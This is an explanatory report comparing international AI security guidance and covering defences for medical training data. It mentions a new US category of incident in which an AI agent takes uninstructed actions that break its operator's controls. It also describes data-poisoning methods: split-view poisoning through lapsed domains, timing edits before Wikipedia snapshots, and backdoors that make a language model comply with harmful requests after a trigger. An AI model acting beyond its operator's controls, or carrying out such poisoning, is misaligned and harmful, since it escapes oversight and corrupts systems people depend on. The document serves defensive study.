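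The 2024 English text also mentions "inversion attacks", but as a threat to information about the algorithm, such as its parameters and structure. ASEAN and the UK use "model inversion" to mean an attack that reveals information about the training data. Someone who searches for "inversion" and reads the passage hastily might record it under the wrong attack.

The framework is guidance, while China's binding duties come from its laws and regulations. When comparing a Chinese text with an English one, applying the protected-party test is safer than relying on the word used in the translation.

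### The UK code, the European standard and Singapore's guidelines

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers only AI security, which the government treats as part of cybersecurity. Its thirteen principles span five phases, from design to end of life. It lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) as attacks that organisations should consider. It doesn't mention federated learning or Byzantine attacks.

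In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so an organisation that ignores one has failed to follow the code but hasn't broken a law by doing so. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply.

Under the code, developers and system operators "shall" analyse threats and manage security risks, but their threat modelling "should" address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Strictly, an organisation could meet every requirement in that provision without considering model inversion. Few security teams would defend that omission, but a hospital that relies on the code in a contract should replace that "should" with "shall" in the contract.

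Other provisions deal with the same attacks in more practical terms:

- Developers must record where public training data came from, because it may contain poison. The government warns that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".
- Developers who let outside customers send queries to a system must have controls against attacks through that connection. A limit on the number of queries is the government's example.
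- Developers should check that a model's outputs do not allow users to reverse engineer training data that isn't public.
- System operators should analyse their logs for changes in behaviour, including changes that poisoning could cause.

The code does not use the term "dataset tampering", but it covers the subject. The government gives a separate role, the data custodian, to whoever controls the data's permissions and integrity. Everyone involved, including end-users, must protect sensitive training data against unauthorised access.

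Under the code, the software company is the developer, and each hospital is both a system operator and a data custodian. All of them must check and clean data, but only as far as they have access to it. The company has no access to the scans, so only the hospitals can check and clean them. This is a weakness if a hospital is the attacker, because nobody else can check its data and the code has no provision for checking the updates it sends.

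The code covers the patient no better than the ASEAN guide does. End-users are employees and consumers who use a system, which excludes her. The code also has a category called "affected entities", but the government defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. A patient whose scan the model ranks too low is directly affected, so on a literal reading she is in neither group. This may be a drafting mistake. The exclusion matters because, under the code, developers and operators should support both groups during and after a cyber incident.

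The UK government planned from the start to base an international standard on the code. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, published it as EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard keeps the code's thirteen principles and five phases, and none of the principles is about federated learning. A European standard has more weight than one government's code because buyers in many countries can cite it in a contract. It is still voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

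Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide. According to ASEAN, the guidelines set out broad principles for owners of AI systems, and the companion guide collects optional practical measures. The guidelines cover both ordinary cyber risks, such as attacks through a supplier, and adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit how models learn. They don't cover AI safety or fairness, so a deployer in Singapore who follows only these guidelines has addressed only the security half of ASEAN's joint principle.

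### NIST's catalogue of attacks

Of these documents, the March 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has the most detail on attacks on AI systems. It also describes the known defences and their limits. It does not cover failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy or bias in a model that nobody attacked. NIST states that the document sets no legal requirement. A company also can't defend itself in a lawsuit simply by saying that it followed NIST.

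The taxonomy's index numbers each attack and separates attacks on predictive systems, like the hospitals' model, from attacks on generative ones. The index is easy to misread because, for predictive systems, "data poisoning" appears only under availability (NISTAML.013), which covers attacks that make a model worse overall. Poisoning that makes the hospitals' model miss small bleeds but otherwise work normally is what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which they list under integrity (NISTAML.024). Backdoors have their own entry, also under integrity.

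Model inversion has no entry in the NIST report's index, but the text describes it under data reconstruction, where it means reconstructing a typical example of a category in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues say the result may resemble the training images but cannot directly reproduce them. The UK definition is much broader and covers any sensitive information about the training data that an adversary infers from a model's outputs. Under that definition, working out that a patient's record was in the training data could count as model inversion, whereas NIST would call it membership inference. Two hospitals could therefore both report that they had "tested for model inversion" after doing quite different tests.

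NIST also calls such attacks "privacy compromises". Vassilev and colleagues explain that "confidentiality" is more common in traditional cybersecurity, but researchers in this field have tended to use "privacy" for the theft of information about a model as well as its data. Searching only for "confidentiality" would therefore miss much of the relevant material.

NIST lists Byzantine attacks under "model poisoning", which includes malicious updates from participants. This is wider than the EU's use of the term, so a provider can't assume that the same measure satisfies both. The word "Byzantine" appears in NIST's discussion of defences, where Vassilev and colleagues describe "Byzantine-resilient" rules for combining updates.

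NIST's taxonomy has no separate entry for dataset tampering. It counts modifying training samples as data poisoning, but leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity guidance. If an intruder uses a stolen password to change labels in a hospital's archive, ordinary guidance covers the break-in, while the taxonomy covers the changed labels. The taxonomy does not cover an employee who alters records to hide a theft, with no thought of the model.

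When the name of an attack is in doubt, it may be easier to start from what the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, and four of them cover the hospital examples:

| What the attacker can do | Hospital example | NIST's name for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insert or modify training data | An outside clinic supplies scans with false labels | Data poisoning, or targeted poisoning |
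| Control the model's parameters or send false updates | One hospital sends invented updates | Model poisoning |
| Alter the scans that the finished model receives, after also poisoning its training data | Someone adds a mark that triggers planted behaviour | Backdoor poisoning |
| Send queries to the finished model | An outsider with an account reconstructs features of old scans | Data reconstruction |

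The part on generative systems covers more than security in the narrow sense. It includes "misuse violations", in which someone gets around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues classify this as a safety matter.

NIST published a draft of the next edition of its taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The summary is almost unchanged, but the new draft by Vassilev and colleagues refers to "SI systems" where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". NIST has also moved the taxonomy to a different series, changing its number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, so someone who checks only the old series could miss the draft. Until NIST issues a final version, the March 2025 edition is safer to cite in a contract or policy.

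### Why US documents now say "SI"

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order changing the federal government's term for AI, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes.

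The order changed only the word, so for now "SI" covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. The statute's definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Both the hospitals' model and a spam filter therefore count as SI in a US federal document. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost every mental task, but "SI" in a NIST document does not mean that the document applies only to very powerful systems.

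Supporters and critics explain the change differently. In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House said the new name conveys what the technology can really do. The Hindustan Times reported that the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

The order mainly makes official guidance less convenient to search. Agencies do not have to change older regulations, contracts or other historical documents, and the order does not change statutes, so a thorough search needs both terms. The keywords for the new draft taxonomy still include "artificial intelligence".

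The definition may also change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI that reflects the capabilities described in the order. As part of the proposal, the adviser must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI. A narrower definition could leave simple predictive systems outside later guidance on "SI", so a contract that uses the term should state which definition applies.

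### A new US line between an attack and an agent's own actions

US agencies have also begun to separate attacks on a system from harmful actions by the system, a distinction close to the protected-party test. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident". An AI agent causes a control incident by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or controls, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target.

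The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If someone plants a backdoor in an agent and later triggers it, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. Poisoning therefore counts as a cybersecurity matter even when the agent does the damage. As with the intent test, investigators may not know at first which kind of incident they have. An event can also be both. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without instructions has caused a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company.

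NIST may organise its wider guidance on incidents in a similar way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A poisoned model that ranks patients wrongly would first fall under Part A, but the hospital would need the kind of advice proposed for Part B to deal with the effects on patients.

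### What the renamed institutes now do

Two government institutes that test AI dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The names are a poor guide to their work.

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

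"Security" in the institute's new name mainly means protecting the country and the public from people who misuse AI. The ASEAN guide uses the word differently. The institute's new focus includes a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud, even though nobody has attacked the chatbot. Its staff also work on attacks against AI systems, and one of them, Xander Davies, is an author of NIST's taxonomy. For the hospitals, the clearest loss is on bias, because a model that serves children badly is now further from the institute's work.

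In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, describes CAISI's job as evaluating and securing commercial AI systems, especially where their capabilities may threaten national security.

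In January 2026 NIST asked for information on the security of AI agents to support CAISI. Collins reports that NIST listed hijacking, backdoor attacks and data poisoning among the risks. CAISI no longer had "safety" in its name, but NIST still gave public safety as a reason for its security work, warning that attackers could threaten it by exploiting new kinds of weakness in agents.

By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions the new name alongside Trump's order on terminology. The renaming seems to have resulted from that order rather than from a new decision about the center's job. For instance, its work on control incidents carries out a recommendation from the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which came out more than a year before the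 order.

Old institute names will remain in documents for years. The title page of the March 2025 taxonomy lists the "U.S. AI Safety Institute" next to the "U.K. AI Security Institute" because the UK had already renamed its institute and the US had not. A policy that assigns a task to one of these institutes should describe the task as well as name the institute.

### The documents compared

Hospitals that train a model together will need more than one of these texts. ASEAN's 2024 guide and NIST's taxonomy cover attacks on federated learning, but neither creates a legal duty. Article 15 will create duties for providers of high-risk systems, but it doesn't mention federated learning. The UK code, the account of security in NIST's risk framework, and the security chapter of ASEAN's 2025 guide don't mention it either. Hospitals in the EU could sensibly combine the legal duty from Article 15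 with NIST's description of the attacks, and state in their contract that "model poisoning" includes false updates from a participant.

| Document | Where it puts safety and security | Coverage of the four attacks | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide, 2024 | One principle, two definitions | Names all four, including Byzantine attacks in federated learning | No |
| ASEAN guide on generative AI, 2025 | One principle, but separate chapters | Names data poisoning; describes reconstruction of data under privacy | No; written for regional policymakers |
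| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Separate characteristics | Names data poisoning; covers theft of training data | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Cybersecurity together with accuracy and robustness; further safety duties in Article 9 | Names data poisoning; covers model inversion as a confidentiality attack | Yes, providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, "Safety and Security" chapter | One chapter, separate commitments | Its security commitments centre on theft of and unauthorised access to models | Signing is voluntary; the duties behind it are law |
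| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024 and 2025 | One word, *anquan*, for both | Names poisoning; the 2024 text uses "inversion" for attacks on the algorithm | No; separate laws and regulations bind |
| UK government code of practice, 2025 | Security only | Names data poisoning and model inversion; covers unauthorised access to data | No, despite the word "shall" |
| ETSI EN 304 223, 2026 | Security only | Builds on the UK code | Only through a law or contract |
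| Singapore's guidelines, 2024 | Security only | Cover adversarial machine learning as a class | No |
| NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 | Security, plus misuse of generative systems | Covers data poisoning and model inversion; puts Byzantine attacks under "model poisoning" and changed training data under "data poisoning" | No; a new draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026 |

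## Protecting a dataset against tampering

Tampering and poisoning need different remedies, because poisoned data can arrive through normal channels and remain exactly as the sender wrote it. If an intruder changes labels in a hospital's archive, the hospital can find the changes by comparing the archive with an earlier copy. The comparison won't reveal false labels on scans that an outside clinic sent, because the earlier copy contains the same labels.

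The hospital needs a trustworthy record of what the data used to be to protect against tampering. To protect against data that were already false when delivered, it has to judge whether the data are true, which is harder, partly because a very small share of bad records can do damage. Official guidance often treats the two problems as one. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, uses "maliciously modified" and "poisoned" as one term, so readers have to work out which control deals with which problem.

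### Hashes, and where to keep them

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file with a public formula. The common formula SHA-256 gives a 64-character code whatever the size of the file. Changing one letter produces a very different code. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. It is easy to do this with a simple checksum that adds up digits, since the digits of 3,750 and 3,570 both add up to 15.

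A large hospital could hash each of its 10,000 scans together with its label, then hash the whole list of hashes. The list would take up only 320 kilobytes. If the final hash no longer matches, something has changed, and the hospital can use the list to find the affected scans. For example, if an attacker relabelled 200 scans that show small bleeds, the hashes of exactly those 200 scans would no longer match.

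A hash stored beside a file offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who can change the file can also replace the hash. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, puts a list of SHA-256 hashes in the same folder as each new export of its text, according to its developers' *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check the hashes to detect a damaged download, but an intruder who controlled the folder could change both the files and the hashes.

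The hospital should therefore keep the final hash where the archive's administrators cannot change it. The other nineteen hospitals could each hold a copy, since the hash would not reveal any scans.

### Signatures and logs

A digital signature lets other people check that a hash came from the right person. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone else can check it with the matching public key.

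RSA, a widely used method, works even with very small numbers. Suppose the hospital's public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, and its secret key is 7. The hospital wants to sign its number of urgent scans, 2,000, and uses the toy checksum as the hash, which gives 2. It raises 2 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

$$2^7 = 128 = 3 \times 33 + 29$$

The signature is 29. To check it, the recipient raises 29 to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

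$$29^3 = 24{,}389 = 739 \times 33 + 2$$

The remainder is 2, which matches the checksum. If an intruder changes 2,000 to 1,800, the checksum becomes 9 and the old signature no longer matches. The intruder would need the signature 15, and calculating it requires the secret key. With numbers this small, anyone could find 15 by trial and error, but real keys have hundreds of digits. The NSA and its partners recommend newer signature standards that should also resist quantum computers.

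A signature can be valid even when the data is false, as when a radiologist signs a false label. An old version of a hospital's archive also keeps its valid signature, so an intruder could replace this year's archive with last year's unless the hospital records which version it has approved.

An append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change them, keeps the versions in order. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

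$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash formula and $h_i$ is the resulting hash. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all of them, so another organisation should keep a copy of the latest hash.

### From collection to training

These controls work best together because different people have access to the data at each step. A provenance record links the steps by documenting where each scan came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since.

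| Step | Who could alter the data | What would show it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Someone on the connection between a clinic and the hospital | The clinic's signature on each scan and label, which the hospital checks on arrival | The clinic signs false data |
| Labelling | Anyone with an account on the labelling tool | A log with the old label, the new label and the signature of whoever changed it | An authorised person enters a wrong label |
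| Storage | Administrators, other staff, or an intruder with a stolen password | Comparison with hashes held outside the archive | An intruder changes the data before anyone computes the hashes |
| Transfer | Someone on the network, or staff at a cloud company | A signature check when the data arrive | An intruder sends an old version that still has a valid signature |
| Training | Engineers who run the training software, or an intruder in that software | A hash check just before training, with the result stored alongside the model | The software alters the data after the check |

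Access limits reduce the number of people who could have tampered with a dataset, though they do not reveal tampering. They also make the log more useful, because investigators can learn very little from an entry made under a shared account.

Labels can change for good reasons, such as a radiologist correcting a mistake. The NSA and its partners therefore recommend that whoever makes a change sign it, and that organisations store lasting changes to data as new entries instead of overwriting the old ones. They also recommend checking the database's certificate whenever a training run uses the database. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the training and audit the whole database.

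The agencies accept that organisations may need to delete old material. A hospital can put hashes of its scans in the log and store the scans elsewhere, so that it can delete a patient's scan without breaking the chain.

### Web addresses whose content changes

Some datasets are too large to distribute as files, or contain images that their makers have no right to copy. LAION-5B, from the non-profit research organisation LAION, is a list of more than five billion web addresses with captions. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, so users download them from those addresses.

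In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated split-view poisoning, an attack on datasets published as lists of image addresses and captions. The maintainer who compiled the list and a user who downloads the images later may see different content at the same address. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, though they cannot change the caption in the published list. Despite its name, split-view poisoning is a form of dataset tampering.

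Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets in 2022 and checked the domains' prices in July 2023. Control of at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset cost no more than $60 a year. That share of LAION-400M's 408 million images is about 41,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M and 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were on domains available for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

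The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged requests to them for a year, answering each request for an image with "not found". Because ordinary web crawlers also visited these domains, the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's addresses under their control and at least half its requests to their domains were for those addresses. They still counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

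The researchers tested the attack's effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. They found no evidence that anyone else had used the attack. In CC3M, a captioned-image dataset for which they had the original images, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Their search in LAION-400M was less thorough because they lacked the original images and could check only a sample of the domains.

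### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many AI developers train on periodic copies of the site, called snapshots. A snapshot preserves any vandalism present when the page is copied, even if an editor removes it five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this timing.

In 2022 Wikipedia made two snapshots a month and copied articles in order of their identification numbers. An attacker could therefore estimate when the system would reach an article from the time it took in the previous snapshot:

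$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the snapshot starts, $t_i$ is the time the system copies article $i$, and "prev" marks the corresponding times in the previous snapshot. If the system copied an article nine hours after the start last time, it will probably do so about nine hours after the start next time. Most of the estimates were right to within about 30 minutes.

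About 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour, long enough for a well-timed edit to get into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. They based these estimates on records of past edits and did not change any articles.

The estimate assumes that Wikipedia does not limit or ban the attacker's accounts. It probably would, so an attacker is unlikely to reach 6.5 per cent of the encyclopedia. But the estimate also assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could keep trying.

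### What maintainers have changed since

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, then came with SHA-256 hashes of the images. LAION's earlier hashes covered only each image's address and caption, so they did not protect the image itself. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

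Publishing hashes helps only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download programs for each, only one program per dataset could check them. Three large datasets released after the researchers' paper first appeared had no hashes.

Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. An image's hash changes even if a website only resizes or recompresses it. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

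LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to this research. The dataset was based on web crawls up to September 2022, so someone could have replaced an image before LAION computed its hash, and the hash would then match the replacement. LAION names two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, while Carlini and colleagues name SHA-256. The older functions allow someone to create two different files with the same hash, so an attacker who supplied the original image could have prepared a harmful one to replace it later.

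In 2024 LAION also used the hashes to remove 2,236 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It identified the links without opening any of them, by comparing the hashes, along with hashes of the addresses, with lists from child-protection organisations and a Stanford researcher. LAION also says the hashes keep unknown images out of a training set, but they do so only for users who run the check.

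Wikimedia has changed its snapshots too, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it reduced them from two a month to one and introduced a new export system. The developers' discussion, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), describes the new files as more stable and does not mention frontrunning. An attacker now has fewer chances each year but can still easily plan around a monthly schedule. Carlini's timing method may not work on the new files, but the old system still produces a separate file of articles that many people use.

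Carlini and colleagues had proposed two stronger measures. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of them from a single malicious edit, since editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. The developers mentioned neither measure in their discussion.

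### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA produced *AI Data Security* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide. Its advice is also useful to hospitals.

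The agencies list ten general practices. Three help detect tampering: provenance records, hashes and signatures. Most of the others, such as access controls, encryption and secure deletion, make tampering or theft harder. The last is to keep reassessing the risks.

For web data, the agencies largely adopt the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. They advise maintainers to publish a hash of each item and periodically download the data again to look for changes. They advise users to check the hashes, discard whatever doesn't match, and use Wikipedia snapshots only if a trusted party has verified them. The agencies repeat the 6.5 per cent figure for Wikipedia but omit the caveat about limits and bans.

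General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many sites. An organisation that can't afford to check such data should not use it until better safeguards exist. This advice is sensible for a hospital, but it would rule out web crawls for many small developers.

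Organisations that buy a dataset or a trained model should consider asking the supplier to certify that it is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier who never looked for compromised data could honestly sign it. A buyer should also ask what checks the supplier ran and what the results were.

The agencies acknowledge that their defences for snapshots depend on trusted people who can recognise a malicious edit. A subtle change may look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model. The agencies also call filtering bad data out of very large datasets a "best-effort endeavor" and have no precise method to prescribe.

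Their advice on telling an attack from ordinary change is less convincing. They say that gradual changes in a system's data or performance more likely come from data drift, where the inputs move away from the training data, while abrupt changes more likely come from an attacker. But one of their own examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could alter a few labels a week. A hospital should treat the speed of a change as a reason to check the logs and hashes, but not decide the cause from speed alone.

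The software company cannot inspect the twenty hospitals' archives, but it could ask each hospital to sign a hash of its training data before every round. If a hospital later admitted an auditor, the auditor could recompute the hash to check whether the data had changed since then, but this would not detect labels that were false from the start.

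## Testing for data poisoning and limiting its effect

Hashes and signatures do not stop a clinic from signing false labels. An organisation that holds its training data in one place can check the data for poisoning before training, or check the model afterwards. Federated learning needs other defences against poisoning through false updates, because the server never sees the data.

### What the attacker wants

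Suppose one of the large hospitals trains its own model on its 10,000 scans. The crudest attacker would supply false labels of every kind to make the model wrong as often as possible. Staff would probably notice, because the model would do badly on ordinary scans.

Another attacker may want errors only on chosen inputs, such as scans with small bleeds. Overall accuracy then falls only slightly, but such scans occur regularly in practice, and a test that includes enough of them will show the problem. A backdoor triggered by a mark in the corner of the image is harder to find, because there may be no marked image until the attacker makes one.

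Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed in 2012 how to calculate false training points that raise the error rate of a support vector machine, then a common type of classifier. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that reads road signs, so that it mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. They were worried about the risk to customers who download a ready-made model or pay someone else to train one.

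### Poisoning as a two-level problem

To choose the best poison, an attacker has to predict what training will do with it. This makes poisoning an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{P,\;|P| \le m} \; G\big(w^{*}(P)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^{*}(P) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z \in C \cup P} \ell(w; z)$$

Here $C$ is the genuine training data and $P$ is the poison, which can contain at most $m$ examples. The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the trainer looks for the parameters $w$ with the smallest total loss over all the examples $z$, without knowing which are poisoned. The resulting model, $w^*(P)$, therefore depends on the poison. On the left, the attacker picks the poison that leads to the model with the greatest gain, $G$.

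If the attacker wants the model to fail generally, $G$ is the error rate on all scans. If the attacker wants it to miss small bleeds, $G$ is the error rate on scans that show small bleeds. If the attacker wants a backdoor, $G$ rises with errors on marked scans and falls with errors on unmarked scans, because errors on unmarked scans could reveal the attack.

A program with one parameter shows how the two levels interact. Suppose it estimates the usual width of a bleed by minimising the total squared difference from the records, which makes its best estimate their average. Nine genuine records of 10 millimetres give an estimate of 10 millimetres. An attacker who can add one record and wants an estimate of 15 millimetres adds a record of 60, because (9 × 10 + 60) / 10 = 15.

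Nobody can work backwards so exactly through a large network, because every guess would require a complete training run. Researchers who attack large models usually write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on the model to learn it during training.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch.

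The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, except for some of the smaller models, which they trained on half or twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size, data quantity and number of poisoned documents three times.

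The attack was meant to plant a narrow behaviour, in which a model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It did so even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

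The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in other experiments. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. But the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers put more of them in each training step, possibly because it then had fewer steps in which to learn from them.

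Gibberish is easy for a model to learn. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its post on the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The hospital can't treat 250 as a safe limit for false labels on scans, because the number needed for an attack there could be much higher or lower.

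### Why a percentage can mislead

A rule that tolerates a fixed percentage of bad data gets weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer accepts up to 0.001 per cent of poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so the rule would work out as follows:

| | Model with 600 million parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
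| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens the rule allows | 120,000 | 2.6 million |
| Poisoned documents the rule allows | About 71 | About 1,550 |
| Compared with the experiment | Fewer than the 100 that failed | Six times the 250 that succeeded |

The rule would protect the small model but allow six times as many poisoned documents as an attack on the large one needs. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the small model's tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the large one's. A limit meant to stop backdoors should therefore be set as a number of documents rather than a share of the training data.

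A percentage makes more sense against an attacker who only wants to lower a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with various shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx k\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens, $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity, and $k$ and $a$ are constants the researchers fitted to their results. A simple theory predicts that $a$ is 2, because a small shift away from the minimum of a smooth loss curve raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the shift. Ten times as much poison would then cause a hundred times the rise in perplexity. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of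 the model and the length of training. A percentage of poisoned tokens that is tolerable for one model may therefore not be tolerable for another.

### False medical facts

Poisoned data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) mixed AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines, in about 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent, according to their result as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The effect is much weaker than that of Souly and colleagues' backdoor, but any user who asks about vaccines may encounter it.

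Alber and colleagues used a percentage to estimate how many articles a larger attack would need. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a press report, quotes their figure of 40,000 articles, costing under $100, for a model trained on two trillion tokens. If false facts work like Souly and colleagues' backdoors, which neither study tested, an attacker would need far fewer articles.

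### Whether poison survives the rest of the process

Developers filter web text before training on it and then train the model further on data they have chosen. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would get through the filters. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on live sites.

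They found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that contained them then passed the filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, about 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data. The estimate comes from one public set of filters, and some of the websites may block automated comments in ways the researchers couldn't see.

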